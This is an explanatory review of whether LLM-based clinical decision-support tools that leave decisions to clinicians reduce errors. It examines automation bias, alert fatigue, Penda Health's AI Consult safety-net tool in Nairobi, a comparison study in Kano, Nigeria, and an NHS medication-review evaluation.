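# Do LLM clinical tools that leave decisions to clinicians reduce errors without adding new harms?

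## What are these tools, and what would count as a new harm?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient, such as the pop-up that appears when a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces the computer-based kind to the 1970s. More recently, developers have begun to build it on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Some of the newer tools check a clinician's work and warn of possible mistakes, but leave every decision to the clinician. This design is appealing because a person can always overrule a bad suggestion. How much protection that gives depends on how often the tools are wrong and what clinicians do when they are.

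### From fixed rules to free text

Older decision support mostly runs on if-then rules. The software checks data from the patient's record against a rule and produces an alert or a recommendation. Anyone can inspect the rule, and the same data always give the same result. But a rule works only if the data are where its author expected them to be. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that reminded staff to vaccinate patients whose spleen had been removed, who face a higher risk of infection. The alert depended on the operation appearing in the record's formal problem list. For most of these patients, it appeared only elsewhere in the record, so staff got no reminder. A second tool was then built to get the operation onto the list.

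Rules are also expensive to write. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, put the cost down to the many rounds of work between developers and clinicians, whose main job is looking after patients. Primary care makes this worse, because almost any problem can come through the door. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, ran into the limit after it built decision trees into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. The trees gave reminders for some common conditions. As Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, they could not cover the variety of cases that Penda's clinical officers see in a day. (Clinical officers are mid-level clinicians with a three-year diploma, and they deliver much of Kenya's primary care.)

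According to the review *A roadmap for medical large language models*, the main difference between LLMs and rule-based systems is that LLMs can process unstructured medical language and pick up how one part of a record bears on another. For example, a clinician can type that a three-year-old has had a runny nose and cough for two days, with a clear chest, and that the plan is amoxicillin. The model can compare the plan with the history even though nobody wrote a rule for that combination.

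That flexibility means nobody has checked the output for a new case in advance, as a committee might check a rule, and wrong answers can read as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured wording makes people more likely to accept bad advice, though it found no study that had tested this directly. For similar reasons, Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, favour hybrids that keep the language model as the interface and couple it to structured logic from clinical guidelines.

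### Four designs

Suppose the child with the runny nose has an ordinary viral cold, and the clinician is about to prescribe an antibiotic that will not help. An LLM could be used in this visit in at least four ways.

Advice-on-request tools do nothing until the clinician asks. The first version of AI Consult, Penda's LLM tool, worked this way. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a button in the electronic record that offered four ready-made prompts, ranging from a full consultation to a check on the clinician's notes, and a text box that showed the model's answer. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany said they worked out a diagnosis themselves and then asked an LLM for a second opinion. A clinician who feels sure of their choice of antibiotic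 has no reason to ask, so this kind of tool can miss a mistake in that choice.

A safety-net tool closes that gap by reviewing the clinician's work without being asked and warning them when it detects a likely error. The later version of AI Consult works this way. Here it would show a warning about the antibiotic as the clinician entered the prescription, and the clinician could then drop the drug or prescribe it anyway.

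In the draft design, the software writes the note, and perhaps the diagnosis and prescription too, and the clinician then edits and signs the text. Brey and colleagues mention drafting notes as a way to cut paperwork. Drafting a treatment plan is a bigger step because the plan already contains a choice of antibiotic, right or wrong, before the clinician has made one.

Finally, there are takeover systems, whose output becomes the clinical decision without a clinician deciding that case first. The clearest example is autonomous prescribing, where the software would issue or refuse the antibiotic on its own. Takeover systems don't have to use an LLM. Sutton and colleagues describe an algorithm at Heidelberg hospital that could automatically replace patients' usual drugs with the equivalents on the hospital's own list, a narrow task with fairly clear right answers.

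*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can do into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level of automation for each. This scheme is more useful for comparing these designs than the single ten-level scale of automation that engineers long used.

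On this scheme, a safety net is highly automated in its analysis, because it examines every case without being asked. It automates the selection of a decision much less, because it only comments on a choice the clinician has already made. Advice on request also has a modest role in selection, but a person has to start the analysis. With a draft, the software makes the first selection and the clinician can veto it. A takeover system automates selection entirely, though a pharmacist may still hand over the medicine, so the last function stays manual.

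If a busy clinician does nothing, a safety net leaves their own plan in place, but a draft signed without reading puts the software's plan into effect, so the design works in practice as a takeover system. Three of the four designs therefore formally preserve clinician autonomy, the freedom to accept, change or ignore the tool's advice, but exercising it takes more effort in some than in others. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing part of it, so a clinician with a safety net may work differently even in visits where no warning appears.

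### Automation bias and alert fatigue

The best-studied change of this kind is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition in which the machine's cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means relying on the alert when one should be checking the patient's data.

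Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong advice, for example when a clinician withholds an antibiotic from a child with bacterial pneumonia because the tool advised against it. An omission error is missing a mistake because the tool raised no warning, for example when a clinician prescribes a drug to a child who is allergic to it, sees no alert, and assumes the prescription is safe. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. This matters for a safety net because it gives that kind of reassurance, either explicitly or by showing no alert, every time it finds nothing to flag.

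Lyell and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the two mistakes. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Each case included one drug that was plainly dangerous for that patient and others that were safe. In some cases the alerts were correct. In others the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. Prescribing the dangerous drug counted as an omission error, and leaving out the safe one because of the false alert counted as a commission error. The students also worked through cases with no alerts, which provided a baseline. People miss dangerous drugs even without software, so only the misses beyond that baseline can be attributed to the software.

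An introduced error is an error in the final decision that the clinician would not have made without the tool. Commission errors usually qualify, but an omission error qualifies only if the clinician, working alone, would have checked again and caught the mistake.

Alert fatigue is nearly the opposite problem. It is the habit of ignoring warnings after seeing too many that do not matter. The danger is that clinicians also ignore the warnings that do matter. The definition in *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* explicitly includes the unjustified overriding of relevant alerts as well as irrelevant ones. A false alarm that a clinician rightly dismisses can therefore cause harm later, by making a correct alarm easier to dismiss. Penda tracks unheeded warnings through visits "left in red", where the tool's last response in at least one category was still its most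 serious warning. Korom and colleagues point out that these visits are ambiguous, because the clinician may not have seen the warning, may not have read it, or may have read it and disagreed.

### Four situations, and why totals mislead

For a single decision, such as whether to give the antibiotic, all of this fits into a small table. The clinician's first choice is either right or wrong, and so is the tool. The tool is right if it warns of a real error and points to the correct choice, or if it gives no warning when the choice was already correct. It is wrong if it warns against a correct choice, misses a real error, or suggests replacing one error with another.

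| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician wrong at first** | Error caught, if the clinician acts on the warning | Error missed, unless the clinician notices it unaided |
| **Clinician right at first** | Correct decision kept | Error introduced, if the clinician follows the advice; otherwise correct decision kept |

Whether a warning prevents or introduces an error depends partly on the clinician's final decision. Ideally, clinicians would accept every correct warning and reject every false one. Accepting every warning would turn each false alarm into an error, while ignoring them all would avoid those errors but also prevent the tool from catching any. Clinicians protect patients by telling good advice from bad, and their acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how well they do this.

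A fall in total errors can hide new ones. In a hypothetical example, clinicians initially get 300 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The tool correctly warns them about 200 of these, and they act on half of the warnings, which removes 100 errors. The tool also raises false objections to 70 of the 700 right decisions, and clinicians follow 28 of them, which leaves 300 − 100 + 28 = 228 errors. A second tool that corrects only 72 errors and introduces none would also leave 228. A study that compares total errors with and without each tool would find the same reduction for both, even though the first tool led clinicians to make 28 mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Those mistakes also affect different patients from the ones who benefited.

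Whether a tool reduces total errors depends heavily on who uses it. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are initially wrong, *c* the share of those that are then corrected, and *i* the share of initially right decisions that become wrong. Total errors fall only if *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *i*. In the example, *c* is one third and *i* is 4%, so the break-even point is an initial error rate of about 11%. If specialists who are wrong in only 50 of 1,000 decisions responded to the same tool in the same way, it would remove about 17 errors and add 38. The same tool could therefore do net good in one clinic and net harm in another. This calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although some harm patients more than others.

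The systematic review *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) makes the same complaint about the older literature: most research shows better performance overall but often fails to recognise the new errors that decision support can introduce. Part of the reason is that filling in the table takes a lot of data. Researchers need the clinician's first decision, the tool's output, the final decision, and an independent judgement of what was correct. Testing the software alone does not capture the clinician's decisions, and *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) objected that most studies had measured the computer's accuracy without having clinicians use it. The radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* uses the fuller method on a small scale, comparing each participant's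 reading of an image before and after the AI feedback and splitting the results by whether the AI was correct.

Even a before-and-after record can't show whether the tool has made clinicians' first decisions worse. If clinicians take less care with those decisions because they expect a check, some of the errors counted in the table as caught by the tool will be errors it helped to cause. This can be detected only by comparison with clinicians who lack the tool. For that comparison, Korom and colleagues ran AI Consult in shadow mode, where the software recorded its advice on the comparison group's visits without showing it to the clinicians.

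### Record, decision and harm

In this literature, "error" covers at least three things. A clinician may examine a child's chest and forget to write it down, which makes a poor record. The clinician may also prescribe an antibiotic for a cold, which is a wrong decision even though it won't harm most children who take it. If the child has a severe allergic reaction to the drug, that is harm to a patient. Harm can also follow from a sound decision, since some people react badly to drugs they need.

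The first two are easy to confuse because reviewers usually see only the record. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians read the visit notes and rated history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment on a five-point scale, where a score of 1 or 2 was meant to mark a clinically meaningful error. A reviewer who finds no mention of a chest examination cannot know whether it took place. So a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings for history-taking without changing what happened during the visit. Treatment ratings are less affected by this problem, because the prescription in the record is normally the one the patient receives, but they still measure decisions rather than health.

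Agweyu and colleagues had reviewers grade the quality of the clinician's initial note, then separately judge whether it raised a safety concern, how likely that concern was to lead to harm, and how severe the harm would be. The reviewers also judged whether the model's output contained a harmful recommendation and, separately, whether that recommendation reached the final record. "Harmful advice" here means advice that could hurt a patient if followed. If the clinician ignores it, no error is introduced, and even an introduced error may not hurt the patient.

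Some harms never show up as wrong decisions. A clinician who correctly rejects a false alarm has still spent time on it while other patients waited. Brey and colleagues note that AI might improve scores yet lengthen consultations or increase inappropriate referrals, and Sutton and colleagues list disrupted workflow and damage to users' own skills among the possible harms of decision support. These are new harms if the tool causes them, but most of them will not appear in a count of clinical errors.

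## How does a safety-net tool work during a patient visit?

AI Consult checks a visit while the clinician is still writing it up. Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, covers five parts of the electronic record: vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, and treatment. When the clinician finishes typing in one of these and moves to another field, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identifiers, to OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o. The clinician can keep working in the meantime. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

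Green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or leave alone. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician has to view and acknowledge before continuing.

The tool responds several times in a visit, partly because clinicians go back and change earlier entries. Korom and colleagues counted 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits in the group with the tool, or between seven and eight per visit. Each check starts a new conversation that doesn't include the model's earlier advice. This may partly explain why one clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

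### An unnecessary antibiotic

In one published case, a 17-month-old child had watery diarrhoea with mucus but no blood. The child had no fever or dehydration, and the laboratory found no parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and planned to give oral rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, a drug that acts against some bacteria and single-celled parasites.

The model rated this plan red, with the explanation that metronidazole has no role in uncomplicated gastroenteritis when tests show no such parasite, so the child would be taking an antibiotic unnecessarily. It recommended stopping the drug, continuing fluids and zinc, and teaching the caregiver the signs of dehydration. The clinician removed the metronidazole.

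The final record also contains a more exact instruction, 115 ml of rehydration fluid after every loose stool. The child weighed 11.5 kg, so this matches the 10 ml per kilogram in the treatment guidance that Penda gives the model. The red alert did not include a dose, so the clinician either knew it or found it elsewhere.

Had the clinician disagreed, they could have acknowledged the pop-up and kept the prescription.

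In another case, a child of two and a half came in with vomiting, and a blood test showed anaemia. The clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis and did not mention the anaemia. A red alert flagged the omission, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. The bacterial tonsillitis stayed in the record, although the child had a normal temperature and a negative test for strep, the usual bacterial cause. The alert did not cover that diagnosis. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) presents the case as a success, and the anaemia did need attention. But a clinician who has just fixed the problem in a red alert could easily assume that the rest of the diagnosis is sound.

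### What the model receives

Penda wrote instructions for a general model rather than training its own, with a different set for each of the five checks. The instructions describe the setting, Nairobi clinics staffed by clinical officers, and define what should count as green, yellow and red. They also include examples that pair invented patients with the responses Penda wants. The model must choose one colour and answer in a fixed format that the record software can display.

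The model receives the patient's data in a separate message, which grows as the visit goes on. For the first check, the message holds little more than age, sex, vital signs and the main complaint. By the treatment check, it also holds the clinical notes, test results, diagnosis, medicines and referrals. The model has no other information about the patient, so if a patient's mother mentions an allergy and the clinician does not type it in, the check can't take it into account.

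Many of the instructions deal with local practice. Penda tells the model not to treat co-trimoxazole as a first choice for urinary infections, because the drug is used to manage tuberculosis in Kenya. It explains that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin antibiotic, presumably because the model had confused the two. It also tells the model not to raise a red alert over missing tests that only a larger hospital would do.

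Red treatment alerts cover wrong doses, major drug interactions and drugs that are dangerous for the patient, such as aspirin for a young child. They also cover unnecessary medicines, including antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness. Korom and colleagues describe red alerts as cases where harm is either likely or severe, but a needless course of metronidazole will do most children little harm. Interrupting the clinician still makes sense because overprescribing is common in Kenya and encourages antibiotic resistance. But clinicians get the same pop-up for a wasteful prescription as for a dangerous one, and have to read it to tell which it is.

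Because Penda wrote the thresholds in ordinary language, they can also contradict each other. The published instructions for vital signs list a breathing complaint with no recorded oxygen level or respiratory rate under yellow, but further down they list the same omission under red, and one of the worked examples also uses red. Someone programming an if-then rule would have had to pick one color, whereas GPT-4o has to resolve the conflict each time it comes up.

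Penda can make the answers more consistent by adjusting the model's settings. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of version 2 at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. In that trial, the model ran at a "temperature" of 0.1, a low setting that reduces random variation between answers. Two identical patients are therefore more likely to get the same colour, but that colour can still be wrong.

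### What went wrong in earlier designs

Clinicians used version 1, the on-request tool that Penda introduced in February 2024, in about 60% of visits. Asking for advice meant interrupting the consultation, and in its own review, Penda found many cases where clinicians had asked, received correct and useful feedback, and not acted on it. Running the check automatically solved the coverage problem, but it meant that Penda, rather than the clinician, had to choose when the check ran.

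Penda first considered running the check when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda then moved the trigger to the point where the clinician leaves a field. But when a red alert about the vital signs appeared while the clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, the software treated the click to acknowledge it as leaving the notes. It then sent the unfinished notes for checking, which could produce another red alert, and so on. Engineers fixed this by no longer counting that click as a trigger.

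Setting the thresholds took longer. Early versions produced too many red alerts about details missing from the patient's history. Korom and colleagues say these requests for more detail were not unreasonable, but that meeting all of them would have required too big a change in how Penda's clinicians write notes. Penda therefore relaxed the threshold for history and kept a strict one for missing vital signs. After the rollout began, clinicians reported more alerts that did not fit local practice. OpenAI's example is warnings about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

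Testing also led Penda to add the other two colours, yellow and green. Yellow let the tool raise moderate problems without interrupting the clinician, which it couldn't do when it had only red pop-ups. Penda added the green checkmark because clinicians were pausing to see whether an alert was coming.

Interruptions remained common even after these changes. At the start of the 2025 study, the tool's first response was red in at least one category in about 45% of visits in the group that had the tool. Some of these alerts reflected real gaps in care. But a tool that interrupts this often depends heavily on most of its red alerts being worth reading, and Penda can't relax the thresholds further without missing more real mistakes.

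Penda staff sat in with clinicians during the first month and found that responses were arriving too late to be useful because many clinics were using the model at the same time. Testing had missed this problem. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time to under three seconds. Early in that month, red alerts were also not reliably visible, and the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

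Penda also considered speed when choosing a model. It decided against "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it judged that clinicians would not use advice that came too slowly, even though these models may handle difficult questions better. The design allows Penda to swap in another model. According to OpenAI, the 2025 study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, while the trial used the May 2025 release. Results from either study may not hold for newer models, which could give better advice or make different mistakes.

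Even a fast response doesn't help if the clinician writes the notes after the patient has left. Some of Penda's clinicians did this, so a patient could be collecting medicines before the tool had checked the prescription. Penda coached them to write notes during the visit and wait for the feedback before moving on. Using the tool therefore changed the order of their consultations, even when it found nothing wrong.

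### How free is the clinician to disagree?

On paper, the clinician's autonomy is complete, but Penda kept track of what clinicians did after a red alert.

Its main measure was the left-in-red rate, the share of a clinician's visits in which the last response from at least one check was red. If the clinician in the diarrhoea case removes the metronidazole, the software runs the treatment check again, and the new response will probably be green or yellow. If the clinician keeps the drug, the last response stays red and the visit counts towards the rate.

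Penda could also use the responses stored in shadow mode to calculate how many visits by clinicians without the tool would have ended with a red response. This comparison is necessary because a red response can clear without anyone seeing it, for example when a clinician fills in a missing detail later in the visit.

After the first month, the rate among clinicians with the tool was only slightly lower than among those without it. Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good, and concluded that clinicians were too often ignoring good advice. It responded with what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Managers and respected colleagues at each clinic, known as peer champions, explained the tool's strengths and limits. Training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Penda's clinical leaders could look up the notes, the model's responses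 and the final record for more than 8,000 calls a day, and used these to offer personal coaching.

Penda also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and told them which tenth of their peer group it placed them in. Many were surprised by their position. Leaders publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well, and champions gave feedback every week. Korom and colleagues present this as positive encouragement and describe no penalties for a poor ranking.

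Even so, the ranking penalizes some decisions more than others. A considered refusal and an unread alert count the same in the rate, so a clinician who correctly overrules a false alarm looks worse than one who gives in to it. In the clinician survey, one respondent who sometimes prescribes injections wrote that "the AI rates me red even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". If that account is right, the visit would have counted against the clinician even though they had documented a sound reason for the injection.

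The measure can also count an alert as resolved when the treatment hasn't changed. For example, a clinician could respond to the alert about metronidazole by keeping the child on the drug and adding a line to the notes that appears to justify it. If the new line clears the alert, it counts as resolved, just as it would if the clinician had removed the drug.

Penda had reason to accept these drawbacks. Its review suggested that most red alerts were sound, and if so, most of the alerts that clinicians ignored were missed chances to improve care. But this supports coaching clinicians on particular cases more than ranking them by the raw rate, because a coach who opens the record can see when an injection was justified and the raw rate doesn't reflect that. Penda could have kept the ranking and excluded justified refusals, though someone would have had to review the refusals to identify them.

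There is little evidence on how free clinicians feel. In discussing their trial, Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews in which clinical officers described AI Consult as an aid that preserved their autonomy. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, the source of those interviews, drew its usage data from February to October 2024, when clinicians had only the version they could ignore by not clicking a button. The study is therefore weak evidence about a tool with compulsory pop-ups and a ranking.

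The trial tested much the same software as the 2025 study but gave clinicians less incentive to follow its advice. Agweyu and colleagues state that nobody added incentives or enforcement to promote use of the tool, although Penda still had its usual audits, peer review and performance feedback. The trial version also let clinicians copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record. This saves typing but moves the tool a little towards the draft design, because accepting the model's wording becomes easier than writing one's own.

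## Do clinicians make fewer errors with a safety net?

Physicians who read Penda's records found fewer errors in visits where the clinician had AI Consult. Penda and OpenAI ran the study between 30 January and 18 April 2025, while Penda was introducing version 2 of the tool.

Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians first, choosing them at random within each of 15 Nairobi clinics because different clinics serve different kinds of patients. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their analysis add up to 39,579. They compared the groups as Penda had assigned them, so a visit counted towards the tool's results even if the clinician ignored every alert.

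They then drew a random sample of 5,666 visits for 108 physicians to rate. The physicians did not know which group a visit came from, or that the study concerned an AI tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 on any part of the visit counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards and leave out the first month, when clinicians were getting used to the tool.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | Number needed to treat | Visits with an error, without and with the tool |
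|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | about 28% and 19% |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | about 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | about 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | about 57% and 50% |

The number needed to treat is the number of visits with the tool it takes for one fewer visit to contain an error. For diagnosis it is 18.1, which corresponds to a drop in the error rate of about 5.5 percentage points (1 ÷ 18.1). A 5.5-point drop that is also a 16% relative reduction implies a starting rate of about 35%. The last column of the table is calculated this way.

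The tool therefore prevented about one treatment error in eight, and half of the treatment plans still contained an error. Error rates are high partly because the scale is strict. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, gets the lowest possible score.

Korom and colleagues also estimate what the tool would do across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. They divide by the numbers needed to treat and get about 22,000 fewer visits with a diagnostic error and 29,000 fewer with a treatment error. The two groups overlap, so they can't be added together. These totals are probably too high. Penda recorded 87,931 visits during the 79 days of the study, a pace of about 406,000 a year, so the 400,000 seems to include visits of every kind. Only about 60% of the recorded visits met the study's criteria. Most of the others were in categories the study excluded, such as requests for over-the-counter medicines,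 dental visits and telemedicine. If the tool helps only in the kinds of visit the study covered, the yearly totals are closer to 13,000 and 17,000.

### How firm are the numbers?

The intervals in the table were calculated as if visits were independent. But Penda randomised clinicians, and a few careless ones could account for many errors in either group. Korom and colleagues therefore fitted models that allow for differences between clinicians and adjust for the clinic and for the patient's age, sex and method of payment. In these models, the reduction in errors was 16.8% for diagnosis and 12.2% for treatment, almost the same as before. The reduction in history errors shrank from 31.8% to 25.3%. The reduction in investigation errors was 9.8%, but the interval now ran from a 19% reduction to a 1% increase, so that result could be due to chance.

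Another weakness is that the physicians often disagreed with each other, even though they had training, worked examples for every score and regular sessions for questions. Two physicians rated the same visit in 1,387 cases. Their agreement on whether an error was present had a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Korom and colleagues call this "fair".

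This makes the error rates rough, since another panel might have put treatment errors well above or below 57%. It affects the comparison between the groups less. The raters were blinded, so their inconsistency should have affected both groups about equally, and random rating mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller. But blinding does not remove a preference that most raters share, such as one for fuller notes.

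Korom and colleagues also gave the rating task to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models' ratings mostly showed larger effects than the physicians' ratings. Both showed a reduction of about 46% in history errors, and the reductions in treatment errors were 21.5% and 19.1%, respectively. Korom and colleagues say this may reflect Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians with AI Consult revise their notes in response to an LLM, and a second LLM may rate the revised notes higher even if the care was no better.

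The models generally agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other, which is a reason to consider LLM graders for large studies. The worry about Goodhart's law remains, because a grader could match physicians on most visits and still favour notes written with an LLM's help, so the physicians' ratings are safer to use. After adjustment for differences between clinicians, GPT-4.1's estimate for treatment fell to 12.8%, very close to the physicians' figure.

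### How much was due to the coaching?

Penda coached and ranked only the clinicians who had the tool, so the main result is the effect of the software and the coaching together.

The first month roughly shows how the software performs without the coaching. Treatment errors fell by 4.3% (interval −3.0% to 11.1%) and diagnostic errors by 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%), but both intervals include no effect. History errors fell more clearly, by 16.7%. Korom and colleagues see the larger reductions from March onwards as evidence that active deployment works. That is plausible, but Penda also fixed slow responses and unreliable red alerts during the first month, and by March the clinicians had had more practice. The intervals for the two periods also overlap, and the reduction in investigation errors was, if anything, larger in the first month. Still, a clinic that only installed similar software would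 have little reason to expect the full 13% reduction in treatment errors.

Some evidence suggests that the alerts themselves helped reduce errors. The tool ran in shadow mode for the comparison group, so Korom and colleagues could identify visits in both groups with at least one red response. With the tool, diagnostic errors were 31.5% lower in visits with a red response about the diagnosis, and treatment errors were 18.0% lower in visits with one about treatment. Both reductions are larger than those across all visits, which would be expected if clinicians were acting on the warnings. However, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red responses as the study went on, so their remaining red-response visits may not have been comparable with those in the other group.

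The study may also have underestimated the effect. The two groups worked side by side, and one clinician reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". If clinicians without the tool improved too, the gap between the groups would shrink.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. It funded the study, supplied the model, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Penda, which developed the tool with the supplier of its record software, also had staff among the authors. Blinding made it hard for these interests to influence individual ratings, and the team published its analysis code. But privacy rules prevent the team from releasing the patient data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

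### The cost in time

Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes attending to a patient with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. At those speeds, a clinician with the tool sees four patients in the time it would otherwise take to see five. In a clinic with a queue, the extra time also delays the patients who are waiting, and the error ratings don't include that delay.

Korom and colleagues found that the two groups took about the same time when the tool ran only a few checks, and that the gap widened as the number of checks grew. They conclude that clinicians spent the extra minutes dealing with the tool's feedback. This is probably right, but each revision to the record triggers another check, so a high number of checks can be a result of the extra work as well as a sign of a complicated patient.

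Clinicians may also have made fewer errors because the tool slowed them down, whatever its advice was. Korom and colleagues reply that treatment errors were less common with the tool even among visits of the same length. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it is weaker than the randomised comparison because the tool itself affects visit length. A firmer answer would need a third group of clinicians who got a simple reminder to stop and check their work.

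### Better decisions or better notes?

The raters saw only the records, so fuller notes could account for some of the improvement. By the end of the study, the median clinical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the largest improvements were in things a clinician can fix by typing more. For example, raters found documentation of a relevant physical examination missing in 45% of visits without the tool and 34% with it.

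Other improvements are harder to explain this way. The share of visits with an inappropriate medicine fell from 59% to 52%, and the share with a probably wrong main diagnosis fell from 26.5% to 23.2%. But even the treatment score depends partly on the notes, because raters judged each prescription against the findings in the record.

The score for investigations counts a missing test as an error but not an unjustified one, which scores 3. A tool could therefore lower the error rate by prompting clinicians to order more tests, justified or not. Raters found unjustified tests in 15.8% of visits with the tool and 13.9% without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

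Some kinds of error hardly changed. Raters found wrong doses in 14.1% of visits with the tool and 13.7% without it, although Penda instructs the model to raise a red alert for a wrong dose. They found an important additional diagnosis missing in 27% of visits in both groups. The tool could still have introduced some errors while preventing a similar number of others.

One way to separate decisions from notes is to have a second clinician examine the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this method at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient first saw a community health extension worker, whose three-year training focuses on outreach and basic care. The worker wrote a plan, received an LLM's comments on it, and could then revise it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.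 The same physician later assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, and asked academic physicians to compare some of the plans on paper.

The workers took the advice seriously. Across 660 visits, they changed the prescriptions in 54%, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. The academic physicians, who had only the notes, rated the revised plans more highly. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. (Their ratings cover 491 visits, because in the earlier ones a software fault had always shown them the original plan first.)

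After the LLM's comments, workers dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but they added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that did come back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that much of the advice didn't help. The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, these were about as likely to move the worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The missing information explains only part of this. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between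 the workers' plans and the physicians'.

This result makes the objection to the Penda study much harder to dismiss. In Kano, physicians who read the notes reached a favourable conclusion about the intervention, but physicians who met the patients did not. Penda and OpenAI also relied on physicians reading notes. Abaluck and colleagues cite the Penda study as an example of this method and note that it can't account for information that a clinician missed or left out of the record.

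The Kano study also weakens the evidence from clinicians' opinions. All 36 AI Consult users who answered Penda's survey said the tool improved the quality of their care. The health workers in Kano also overwhelmingly found their LLM's feedback helpful, but the physicians who saw the same patients found little benefit.

The Kano results still don't show that Penda's gains were limited to the written records. The Nigerian tool was a prototype that commented once on a finished plan, whereas AI Consult checks a visit at five points, and Penda coached clinicians to use it. The workers in Kano knew that a physician would treat the patient regardless of what they wrote, and in 77% of visits they said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician. The physicians' plans are also an imperfect standard, since two competent doctors can treat the same patient differently. The Kano study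 is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

Given both studies, the improvement in history-taking at Penda is the least convincing evidence that care changed. The fall in inappropriate medicines is more convincing because raters could see the prescription itself, but the size of that fall is uncertain.

### Finding problems in existing records

Running an LLM over old records is easier than organising a live study, and can show what the model is able to detect. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, on the records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside in England. The model received each patient's coded history and had to identify medication problems and propose solutions. An experienced clinician then graded its answers for 277 patients.

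The model flagged every patient whom the clinician judged to have a problem, a sensitivity of 100% (interval 98.2% to 100%). It raised no concern for 83.1% of the patients without one, so it gave a false alarm for about one in six of them. The researchers deliberately included many high-risk patients. In an ordinary population, where fewer patients have a problem, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings.

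The NHS model was much better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying what it was. It identified all of the problems and proposed the right response for only 46.9% of patients. Failures to take account of context outnumbered factual errors by six to one. For example, the model was overconfident when the record left room for doubt, or applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. It also misunderstood how care works in practice. Unlike AI Consult, it had no worked examples or guidelines to consult.

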